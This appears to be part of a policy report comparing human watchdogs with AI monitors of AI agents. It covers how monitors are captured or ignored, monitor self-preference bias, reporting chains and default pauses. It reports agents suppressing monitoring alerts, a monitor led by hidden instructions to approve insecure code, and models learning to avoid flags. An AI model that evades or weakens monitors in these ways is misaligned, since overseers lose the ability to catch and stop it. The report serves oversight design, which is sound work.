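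A second recipient helps if it is independent of the first. Brazil's auditors report to prosecutors, who don't need the mayor's permission to act. Parliament was a weaker second recipient in the pension case, because the government that refused to pay had a majority there. Coroners can also turn to a second recipient. According to Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026), guidance from the Chief Coroner suggests that they tell the bereaved family when a reply is missing, and send an inadequate reply to a national body or regulator that oversees the organisation. The law firm worries that this may prolong the family's distress.

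A duty to reply seems to produce letters more reliably than action. Some late replies arrived after the first public list of non-responders, and by September 2025, when the Chief Coroner (2025) published her annual report, 16 of the 713 reports she counted for 2024 still lacked at least one reply. That figure of about 2% covers only replies still missing months after the deadline and the public naming, and it doesn't measure what the other replies promised, though Clyde & Co take it as a sign of a "broadly effective system". A duty to reply also did not lead the FAA to require ADS-B In.

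Public tracking makes delay visible, and some bodies that track their recommendations have good results. Agencies have implemented about 77% of the recommendations on duplication and cost savings that GAO has made since 2011, according to the news site FedScoop. They have had up to 15 years to act on them, and they may welcome advice that saves them money. The NTSB also tracks its recommendations publicly, with mixed results. It closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Of those addressed to the FAA, it closed nine as acceptable and six as unacceptable, and another 60 remained open with a response it considered unacceptable. Anyone could look up those 60, but readers with no power over the FAA could do little about them.

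Recipients also act sooner when a recommendation is easy to carry out. WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026) reports that after the Washington collision, the FAA and the Army agreed to close a helicopter route and to stop relying on pilots to keep aircraft apart by sight. Neither change needed new equipment, whereas the recommendation to adopt ADS-B In does, and it still depends on a law that has not passed.

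Institutions also resist oversight for reasons other than money. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* (2026) describes a dispute over the European Commission's decision to withhold a risk assessment that the social media platform X sent it in September 2023. The European Ombudsman maintained her finding of maladministration. Releasing a document the Commission already had would have cost almost nothing, so it must have had other reasons for withholding it, perhaps related to its dealings with X.

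Backing a monitor with someone else's credible threat of punishment has the best experimental support, since the factories with most to fear from Gujarat's pollution board made nearly all the pollution cuts. Sepsis alerts worked without that threat because nurses and doctors did not need it to respond. In banking, the threat of huge fines has led to a very large number of reports that few people read.

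These exceptions make more sense if the conditions partly replace one another. Suppose a recipient acts on a report when

B + q·S > C.

Here B is what the recipient gains from solving the problem, q is the chance of a penalty for refusing, S is the size of that penalty and C is the cost of acting. A willing hospital has a high B and needs no threat. Public tracking and a second recipient can raise q, but they achieve little if S is close to zero. For the dirtiest factories, C was high but q·S was higher. In the pension case, C was billions of pounds, and a government with a secure majority had little to fear from refusing. The formula doesn't account for mistakes, which matter in the OpenAI case because a responder who thinks an alert has a harmless cause will underestimate B.

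### Ignored reports and captured watchdogs

A watchdog is ignored when the recipient of its work doesn't act on it. Capture happens earlier, when the watchdog comes to serve those it watches, so a damaging report may never be written. The two can look the same from outside because both may leave a company with a clean record.

| Failure | Example | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring through silence | Missing replies to coroners | Anyone who counts replies |
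| Ignoring through acceptance without action | Air-safety recommendations still open after five years | Anyone who checks again later |
| Ignoring through a threshold set too high | The ChatGPT user whom OpenAI banned but did not refer | Someone who rereads cases below the threshold |
| Ignoring because no decision-maker hears | The agents' message board, which one OpenAI team saw in May and security leaders did not know about in July | Someone who follows a warning through the organisation |
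| Capture through appointment | The police minister whom Zuma had appointed, reviewing Zuma's own home | Anyone who knows who chose the reviewer |
| Capture through pay | Gujarat's auditors, paid by the factories they audited | Someone who repeats the measurements |
| Capture through access | AI evaluators who depend on the company for data | Someone who has seen the rest of the data |
| Capture through budget | The White House withholding money from the inspectors general's council | Anyone who can read the accounts |
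| Capture through dismissal | USAID's inspector general, dismissed a day after a critical report | Anyone |

Capture did not succeed in every case. METR criticised Anthropic sharply despite depending on it for access, and USAID's inspector general lost his job because he had not given in. His dismissal could still influence his successors.

Fixing one failure can produce another. For example, a deadline may only replace silence with empty promises. If the threshold for reporting is too high, neither a deadline nor a public list helps, because there is no report to answer. A high threshold and a lost warning are the hardest failures for outsiders to see, and they were central to both OpenAI cases. In the ChatGPT case, outsiders learned of the flag only because eight people died.

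Capture through a budget can also happen quietly. In the Netherlands, inspectorates depend on their ministries for money, press relations and research plans, according to *Horizontal Accountability*, a country assessment by Sustainable Governance Indicators. A minister can tell them to leave a subject alone or inspect it more closely, and the ministry influences how others judge the inspectorates' performance. Under such an arrangement, a minister can keep inspectors away from an awkward subject without dismissing anyone, by leaving it out of next year's plan.

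A watchdog's headline figures are a poor guide to its independence. CIGIE, the coordinating council for American inspectors general, says in its *Annual Report to the President and Congress* that they identified about $65.6 billion in potential savings in fiscal 2025. That is only about 8% below the $71.1 billion they claimed for 2024, despite the dismissals early in the year, though the two totals may not count the same things. Audits take a long time, so some of the 2025 savings probably came from work that the dismissed inspectors had begun.

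### A model of intimidation

Fear can also lead to capture, and it can affect a watchdog's sources as well as its staff. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers it examined had suffered retaliation. Well-documented cases are probably worse than average, but they are also the ones a potential whistleblower is likely to have heard of.

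Keeping the reporter's name secret may not protect their identity. If an auditor visits only after receiving a report, the culprit can infer from the visit that somebody talked. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) looked at case studies from a British whistleblowing charity and found that usually only a few people had known the facts, and sometimes only one.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game between three players. A monitor sees what an agent does and may report it to a principal, who decides whether to intervene. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal responds too closely to reports, the agent can tie the punishment to reporting, and the monitor stops reporting. The principal must therefore sometimes intervene without a report and sometimes not intervene after one.

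A simplified example shows how this works. A manager steals from a firm, and only the bookkeeper knows. An auditor visits in a given year with probability a if she reports him and b if she doesn't. She feels strongly enough about the theft to accept an expected loss of up to G = £6,000 for reporting it. The manager threatens to make her lose an amount R, perhaps by cutting her pay or dismissing her, whenever an auditor comes. Reporting raises her risk of that loss by a − b, so she stays silent if

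R·(a − b) ≥ G.

The smallest threat that silences her is a loss of G/(a − b). To keep the threat believable, the manager has to carry it out after every audit, including audits she did nothing to cause. Suppose that carrying it out hurts him as much as it hurts her, since he loses a good bookkeeper. He then loses an average of b·G/(a − b) a year by keeping her silent.

| Chance of an audit after a report | Chance of an audit without one | Smallest threat that silences her | Average yearly cost to the manager |
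|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | £6,000 | £0 |
| 100% | 20% | £7,500 | £1,500 |
| 60% | 20% | £15,000 | £3,000 |
| 20% | 20% | No threat works | Not applicable |

Under the first rule, the auditor promises to follow up every report but receives none, because the manager's threat keeps her silent. No auditor comes, and the manager loses nothing by making the threat because he never has to carry it out. If the theft brings him £2,500 a year, it is still worth his while to keep her silent under the second rule, but not under the third. Under the third rule he gives up the threat, she reports him, and an auditor comes 60% of the time.

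The fourth rule goes too far because it makes reporting perfectly safe by giving reports no effect, which leaves no reason to report. An auditor who dislikes leaving 40% of reports without a visit could instead visit after every report and in a third of the years without one. Silence would also cost the manager £3,000 a year under that rule, but the auditor would have to do more audits. The example leaves out the chance that unprompted audits might find theft, which would make stealing even less attractive.

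The blurring protects her only if it makes the manager give up the threat. If he gained £10,000 a year from stealing, he would pay for her silence even under the third rule, and one year in five she would suffer the larger punishment for a report she never made.

### How much randomness a reporter needs

The bookkeeper might also want to know how much an audit reveals about whether she reported. If she reports under the 60% rule, an audit will come and make the manager suspect her 60% of the time. If she stays silent, he will wrongly suspect her 20% of the time. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, measure exposure by the largest possible gap between these two rates, which is 40 percentage points here. They want an auditor to keep the gap below a chosen limit over a whole series of audits, even if the culprit knows everything except whether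 one particular report exists.

They prove that simple randomising is an inefficient way to do this. Suppose an auditor chooses among ten organisations, sometimes at random and otherwise by picking the one with the most reports. To keep the gap to ten points, the auditor has to choose at random at least 89% of the time. The most-reported organisation then has at most a 20% chance of being audited, compared with 10% under a pure lottery.

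Richter and Kusner propose adding random noise to a running count of reports and auditing the organisation with the highest result. In their simulations this did much better for the same level of protection. But it works well only when one organisation has clearly more reports than the rest, because no single report may have much influence on the choice. The method therefore suits a large factory where dozens of workers have seen the same thing. It would also protect a lone bookkeeper who reported a problem, but the auditor would usually choose a different organisation.

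Workers seem to complain more when they can deny having done so. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed employees of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone about their supervisors. For a randomly chosen group, the survey automatically recorded some answers as complaints whatever the worker had said, so nobody could tell from a recorded complaint whether the worker had made one. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from a base of 1.5% of workers, and reports of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%. Reports of threatening behaviour, which workers had already been more willing to mention, rose by 45% from 9.9%. The experiment, which covered 2,245 workers according to VoxDev, gives good evidence that deniability increases complaints, but it didn't test whether supervisors then behaved better.

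Deniability can't protect someone who signs a report. USAID's inspector general published his findings under his own name, so the president didn't have to guess who was behind them. A named watchdog needs secure tenure, pay and access instead. Even a secure job may not be enough when a report needs support from colleagues. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models British hospital staff who may share some blame for a problem and whose careers depend on managers. In the model, protecting the whistleblower's job doesn't affect whether colleagues offer support, because their own risks stay the same. This result is proved only for the model, but it could explain why some whistleblowers are left isolated despite legal protection.

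### Is enforcement power the real cure?

The simplest response to all these failures is to let watchdogs give orders. Clyde & Co say that when a duty carries no penalty, organisations concerned about their reputation are likely to reply to coroners, while others ignore them without consequence. TLT warns that coroners' reports could become "a procedural formality". The experiments in Gujarat and Brazil partly support giving watchdogs the power to issue orders, since factories and mayors seem to have responded mainly to the risk of a penalty.

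Opponents reply that a watchdog with the power to punish gets less cooperation. Besides Hertogh's study, they can cite ten Berge and Langbroek's *The surplus value of the ombudsman* (2005), which concluded that Dutch ombudsmen contribute something to government that the courts do not. Neither study included an ombudsman with binding powers. The Chief Coroner makes a different argument. She accepts that replies sometimes do not arrive because nobody can enforce the duty to reply, but thinks that coroners, who "are judges, not regulators", should not chase them.

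Britain's non-binding recommendations also led to lawsuits, which weakens the objection about litigation. The people who had lost out, rather than the government, brought those lawsuits.

The most serious objection is that heavy penalties can ruin the information that enforcement depends on. Takáts showed how large fines could lead banks to report everyone. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, found a similar danger when several people could accuse the same abuser. If conviction brings a very heavy penalty, an abuser has good reason to avoid having more than one victim who might speak up. A victim can then expect less support from others, and may stay silent for fear of being the only accuser. Someone with a false grievance has more reason to expect support, because another person is more likely to have a real one. In the model, reports can become almost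 useless as evidence, and abuse becomes common. One remedy they suggest is to reduce the penalty.

On balance, the evidence favours keeping the power to punish but giving it to someone other than the watchdog, as Gujarat's reformed audits did. Officials can then talk to an investigator who can't punish them, but can still face consequences if they persistently refuse. The arrangement depends on the second body being willing to act, and South Africa's National Assembly was unwilling to do so over Nkandla.

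## Designing AI monitors and the processes that act on their reports

Lessons from human watchdogs about who receives a report and what happens next should mostly apply to AI monitors, because people usually still have to act on the report. But the monitor itself differs from a human watchdog, and some of the differences help while others hurt.

### Where the comparison with human watchdogs breaks

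An AI monitor has no career or reputation to protect. Nobody can threaten its job or offer it another contract, so the model of intimidation applies only to the people around it, such as the reviewer who passes on its flags. But having a reputation to protect also makes a watchdog careful. An air-crash investigator who gets a cause wrong in public will have more trouble persuading people to accept the next recommendation. A monitor loses nothing by raising false alarms, so its operator has to notice and correct them.

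A monitor can also read almost everything. Gujarat's auditors visited a factory three times a year, while OpenAI's monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Random selection is therefore less important for the monitor, but it still matters for the reviewers, who can read only a sample.

The company can copy, edit or switch off its monitor. Copying lets it use a good monitor on every project at once, but the copies tend to make the same mistakes, whereas a hundred different auditors would make different ones. Editing makes capture much easier. A president who wants a more lenient inspector general has to dismiss the current one, which draws attention, but a company can make its monitor more lenient by changing a sentence in its instructions, without any outsider knowing. An engineer who is tired of false alarms might make the same change without intending any harm.

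An AI monitor can normally report only through the channels its operator gave it, and if they all lead to one team, that team can keep a warning to itself. Unlike a human employee, the monitor can't resign in protest or go to the press. The public learned about the argument inside OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge account because people talked to a newspaper.

AI agents also differ from the officials whom auditors watch. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. Brazil's mayors stole less because a conviction could end their careers, but an AI agent that shuts down after one task has no career to lose. A company can retrain a model on the behaviour its monitor flags, but the model may learn to avoid being flagged rather than to stop misbehaving.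 Much of the benefit of audits in Indonesia and Brazil came from deterrence, and an AI monitor may have little deterrent effect. If so, its value depends on catching incidents and getting someone to stop them.

### Leniency towards the same or related models

Gujarat's auditors were lenient because the factories paid them, but an AI monitor may be lenient because it is the same model as the agent it watches, or a closely related one.

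Researchers have mostly studied this bias with AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 real questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed that same answer. Since this compares rankings of the same answer, differences in answer quality can't explain the bias. Showing the judges which model had written each answer weakened the bias slightly, so hiding authorship doesn't remove it.

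Precise criteria don't remove self-preference bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a computer could check, such as whether a program passed a test. When work had failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if it was their own. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to do so, though it made few mistakes of any kind.

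A different model from the same developer may not be independent enough. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open-weight models, and no judge graded its own answers. Even so, judges gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. Adjusting for human opinions of quality did not reduce the effect. Judges seemed to favour text they found easy to predict, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61%.

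The bias varies between models. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favoured their own answers and one was close to neutral. A company therefore has to measure its own monitor's leniency.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to spotting misconduct than grading medical answers is. They asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions such as changing code or forwarding confidential email. Models tended to rate an action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when it appeared in a fresh conversation. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve insecure code that hidden instructions had led it to write. More reasoning did not reliably help, but starting a fresh conversation for the review largely avoided the problem.

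Khullar and colleagues also showed how a company could miss this bias. In a coding test, a monitor working in a fresh conversation scored working code above broken code 99% of the time. The figure fell to 89% when the model rated its own code in the same reply, but stayed at 99% when a different model rated the code under the same arrangement. A company that tested its monitor only on stored examples from other models would overestimate its reliability.

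One remedy is to add a monitor from another developer's model family. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias without eliminating it. An outside model may be weaker than the company's best one, so it makes more sense as a second monitor than as a replacement.

### How well people check an agent's work

People who check AI agents' work can also miss faults and still be confident in the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people used a coding agent for programming tasks. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the visible checks didn't reveal. People fixed the fault in only 28 of these tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

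People did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they tested something relevant to the task in only 40. In 35 the test produced evidence of the fault, in 30 they understood it, and in 26 they fixed it. They fixed two more faults in other ways. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example that came with the task might not have shown this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have.

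A flag should show the reviewer which action looks wrong and which rule it may have broken. Even so, a clearer display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

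The programmers had no flag to warn them, so a reviewer reading a flagged transcript may do better. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research in this field relies on artificial tasks or theory. Outsiders still can't tell how often AI companies' reviewers judge flags correctly.

### An example of the reporting chain

An example with invented numbers can show where a company should spend its effort. Suppose AI agents cause 100 real incidents, and each probability below applies to the incidents that got through the previous step.

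| Step | Probability | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags the incident | 0.95 | 95 |
| The flag survives the automated filters | 0.80 | 76 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 0.70 | 53 |
| Someone stops the agent in time | 0.50 | 27 |

The monitor catches 95% of incidents, but the company stops only about 27%. Raising detection to 99%, or even 100%, would increase that to only about 28%. Improving the filters from 80% to 90% would increase it to 30%.

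Now suppose the agent pauses whenever a reviewer escalates a flag, unless someone decides otherwise. If this raises the last probability from 0.5 to 0.95, the company stops about 51% of incidents without changing the monitor, filters or reviewers. The remaining 0.05 allows for late pauses and for people who wrongly let the agent continue, as OpenAI's staff did when they restarted the tests in July.

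Making any step perfect multiplies the final result by one divided by the probability that the step works. Perfecting a step that already works 95% of the time improves the result by about 5%, while perfecting one that works half the time doubles it. A company can't use this rule without measuring every step, and detection is the easiest one to measure.

### Counting the false stops

A default pause also stops harmless work. Suppose the 100 incidents occur among a million agent sessions, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, or about 1,000 in all. The filters let 200 of these false alarms through, and reviewers escalate 20. Managers stop five of those 20 sessions when there is no default pause, but 19 stop when there is one.

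| When the agent stops | Real incidents stopped | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| When a manager decides to stop it | 27 | 5 |
| When a reviewer escalates, unless someone objects | 51 | 19 |
| When a flag survives the filters, unless someone objects | 72 | 190 |

If a false stop costs £5,000 in idle computers and staff time, the default pause after review adds 14 false stops, at a cost of £70,000. It also stops 24 more incidents, at about £2,900 per incident. Pausing before review stops about 21 more incidents but adds another 171 false stops, which works out to about £40,000 per extra incident stopped.

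Whether £40,000 is too much to pay depends on the incident. It is a small amount for preventing a break-in at another company, but far too much when the worry is that an agent might post a test result in the wrong place. A company can pause before review for the most serious kinds of flag and after review for the rest.

The rarity of real incidents matters too, as it did in the base-rate example. If the million sessions contained one incident instead of 100, the default pause after review would still add about 14 false stops but prevent only a quarter of an incident on average, so preventing each incident would cost about £290,000.

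### Getting a warning to someone who must act

Every serious flag should go to someone outside the team whose work it concerns. Otherwise a warning can get stuck, as happened at OpenAI with the warning about the agents' message board. American inspectors general avoid this problem by reporting to Congress as well as to the agency head. In a company, the second recipient could be a safety or security office under a different manager. That office should get only serious flags, or it will soon have more than it can read.

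Recipients also need a deadline for replying that suits the speed of the agents. The Department of Transportation gets 90 days, which may be reasonable for a new regulation, but at Hugging Face the first secrets leaked within minutes. The recipient should describe the action taken or give a reason for doing nothing, and the second recipient should judge whether the reply is good enough, as the NTSB does.

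If nobody responds by the deadline, the activity should pause. Without this default, missing the deadline only adds to the record of inaction, much as the FAA's correspondence documented 17 years of disagreement over ADS-B In. OpenAI's 30-minute rule goes further by requiring a pause when staff are still unsure.

The person on call must have the authority to stop the work without asking the team that wants the results. It is unclear whether OpenAI's on-call staff had that authority in June. Someone outside that team should have to agree to a restart, because the restart on 7 July undid the protection the stop had given.

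*The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of scientists using agents in a biology laboratory, notes that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. It recommends giving people oversight duties only if they also have the time, training, authority and expertise to carry them out. The company also has to accept some mistaken stops, because an engineer who is blamed for each one will soon learn not to press the button.

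### Keeping the monitor out of the watched team's hands

Neither the agents nor the watched team should be able to edit the log of flags and decisions. OpenAI has disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A separate log would preserve the evidence, but it can't record an alert that the system never sent. The monitor should therefore send a regular signal that it is working, and the agents should pause if the signal stops.

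The log should also record who read each flag, what they decided and why. The chair of the inspectors general's Integrity Committee, for example, dropped a safeguard without recording the decision.

Logging everything an agent does can cost too much to be practical. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up clients, where storing and processing every reasoning step and tool use would be too expensive. They recommend keeping more detail where the risk is greater, so an agent that checks loan applications would leave a fuller record than one that summarises meetings. Detailed logs also contain private information, which is a reason to limit who can read them and how long the company keeps them.

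The watched team should not control the monitor's instructions, threshold or computing budget. The White House was able to shut down the inspectors general's council just by controlling its funding, and a research team could weaken a monitor just by moving it to a cheaper model. Paying auditors from a central fund, as in Gujarat, is a better arrangement. In an AI company, a separate office could control the monitor's budget and test and approve each change to its instructions. That office and the watched team would still report to the same executives, so this would protect the monitor from the team but not from the company.

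### Finding out whether the chain works

A company can measure how well warnings travel from a monitor's flag to the decision to stop by adding invented incidents that reviewers can't distinguish from real ones. Gujarat's re-checks tested auditors in a similar way. Tracking each invented incident shows where real warnings would get lost. Some of these incidents should come from the model that the monitor will watch, because stored examples from other models can hide the monitor's leniency.

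Seeded cases may also keep reviewers alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without faults came in between. Very few people were tested, with six in the second group. Performance also improved from 28% to 51% after participants saw how their first three solutions had done, although practice may explain some of that. Reviewers can improve in this way only if they learn whether they were right.

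A reviewer who expects frequent tests may mistake a real incident for another test. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake in June, when an alert about hacking seemed normal to them during a hacking test. Reviewers should therefore have to treat every flag as real until they have made their decision.

The number of flags also needs a limit. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a budget that each approval request depletes, making the next approval more automatic. Its results come from modelling, not from observing reviewers, but they match what happened at the medical centre whose software produced 48 alerts per admission. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among cybersecurity analysts, who can face thousands of alerts a day.

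To keep a limit from becoming a way of hiding flags, the company should rank the flags, have people read a random sample from below the cut-off, and count the ones nobody read. It can also save money by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what looks suspicious. Anthropic used this method to cut the extra computing cost of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1%, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

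The company should publish its figures for each step, including delays and false stops. GovAI has already asked for several of these. Publishing them would disclose much less about how a monitor works than publishing its instructions would, and an outside evaluator could check the figures.

For now these choices depend mostly on company policy. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that many agents may not fall into that category. Lawmakers have also delayed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

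### A monitor that only reports

The simplest arrangement is a monitor that reports to people and does nothing else. A mistaken flag then wastes only some of a reviewer's time, and people still make every decision about the agent. A company can deploy such a monitor quickly and learn how often it is wrong before giving it more power.

The main weakness of reviewing sessions after they end is delay. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents worked this way, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing their output and have to supervise the agents as they run. In March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. A report at the end of that session would have come too late to prevent the exposure, though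 it could have helped with the clean-up.

A report-only monitor can also create misplaced trust. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight produces an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so. A company might point to its monitor as proof of safety even though nobody has to act on what it finds.

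The arrangement is still reasonable for work that is easy to undo, such as draft code that nobody has used yet. It also suits patterns that emerge over weeks, where stopping one session would achieve little and the right response is to retrain the model or change its permissions.

### A monitor whose reports trigger a pause

Under the second arrangement, a serious flag pauses the agent until a person decides what to do, which gives the monitor a temporary veto.

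*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested a related kind of supervision, with somewhat encouraging results. AI supervisors watched agents do simulated office work for an online shop. Before an agent took an irreversible action, such as issuing a refund, the supervisor could substitute a different action, but only once per run. In 62 runs that were heading for failure, this raised the agents' success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the supervisor. The supervisors also intervened between one and eight times in 25 runs that were heading for success, and did almost no damage.

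But 71% of the runs in the experiment were heading for failure. If only one run in 1,000 were, even the supervisor with the fewest false alarms would interrupt about 40 good runs for every bad one. The agents were also making honest mistakes and had no reason to hide them. One of the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards was the worst of the five at preventing them live, so a company should not choose a live monitor by how well it diagnoses failures in finished transcripts.

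Automatic pauses can be expensive, and stopping an agent halfway through a job, such as moving a database, may itself cause harm. Engineers can reduce this harm by choosing safe stopping points in advance, though a fast-moving attack may not allow time to reach one. Staff who see many needless pauses may also start to approve every restart without reading the flag, and seeded cases will show whether this is happening. The company can limit pressure to weaken the monitor by agreeing beforehand on an acceptable number of false stops and letting only the separate office change the threshold.

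### A monitor that can block actions or alert outsiders

A monitor with more power could block an action or report it to someone outside the company. These powers need to be considered separately because the first is directed at the agent and the second at the company.

Blocking prevents harm that a pause within half an hour would come too late to stop. But people tend to work around an office that can veto their work. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials about digital projects, which data protection and security units could veto. Many described the relationship with these units as adversarial, and some said that teams censored themselves or cut back their projects before involving them. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, but an AI team might similarly move its work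 to places where the monitor has no veto.

A general veto would also give the AI monitor and whoever writes its instructions a great deal of power. If the monitor shared the agent's blind spots, it would let dangerous actions through, and staff might treat any action it didn't block as approved. The best reply is to limit blocking to a short list of actions that are hard to reverse and rarely legitimate, such as deleting security logs or sending passwords outside the company. A named person could override a block after recording the reason. Ordinary software can enforce much of this list without an AI model's judgement.

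The argument for letting AI monitors alert outsiders is that a company couldn't then bury a warning about itself. One serious objection is that false alarms could expose users' private conversations or trade secrets, or send armed police to the home of someone writing a novel. Another is that an AI system would be deciding what information about people and companies to share, and with which institutions.

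A fixed rule would remove most of that discretion. If nobody inside the company had answered a highest-severity flag within seven days, the system would automatically notify an outside body that people had named in advance. Like an inspector general's seven-day letter, this would give managers time to respond but would not let them keep the matter secret. The notice could give the flag's date and type without the transcript. To do more than receive reports, the outside body would need the right to see more on request, and either the power to act on what it found or an ally who could.

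For AI agents inside a company, pausing has the strongest argument of the three arrangements, with blocking reserved for the short list. The company controls the computers, so a pause can contain the danger while people investigate. But suspending a dangerous user's account does nothing to protect the people around that user. A referral to the police may be the only step that helps. Because a referral could harm an innocent user, there is a strong reason to leave the decision to a person, who should have a deadline and a second reader.
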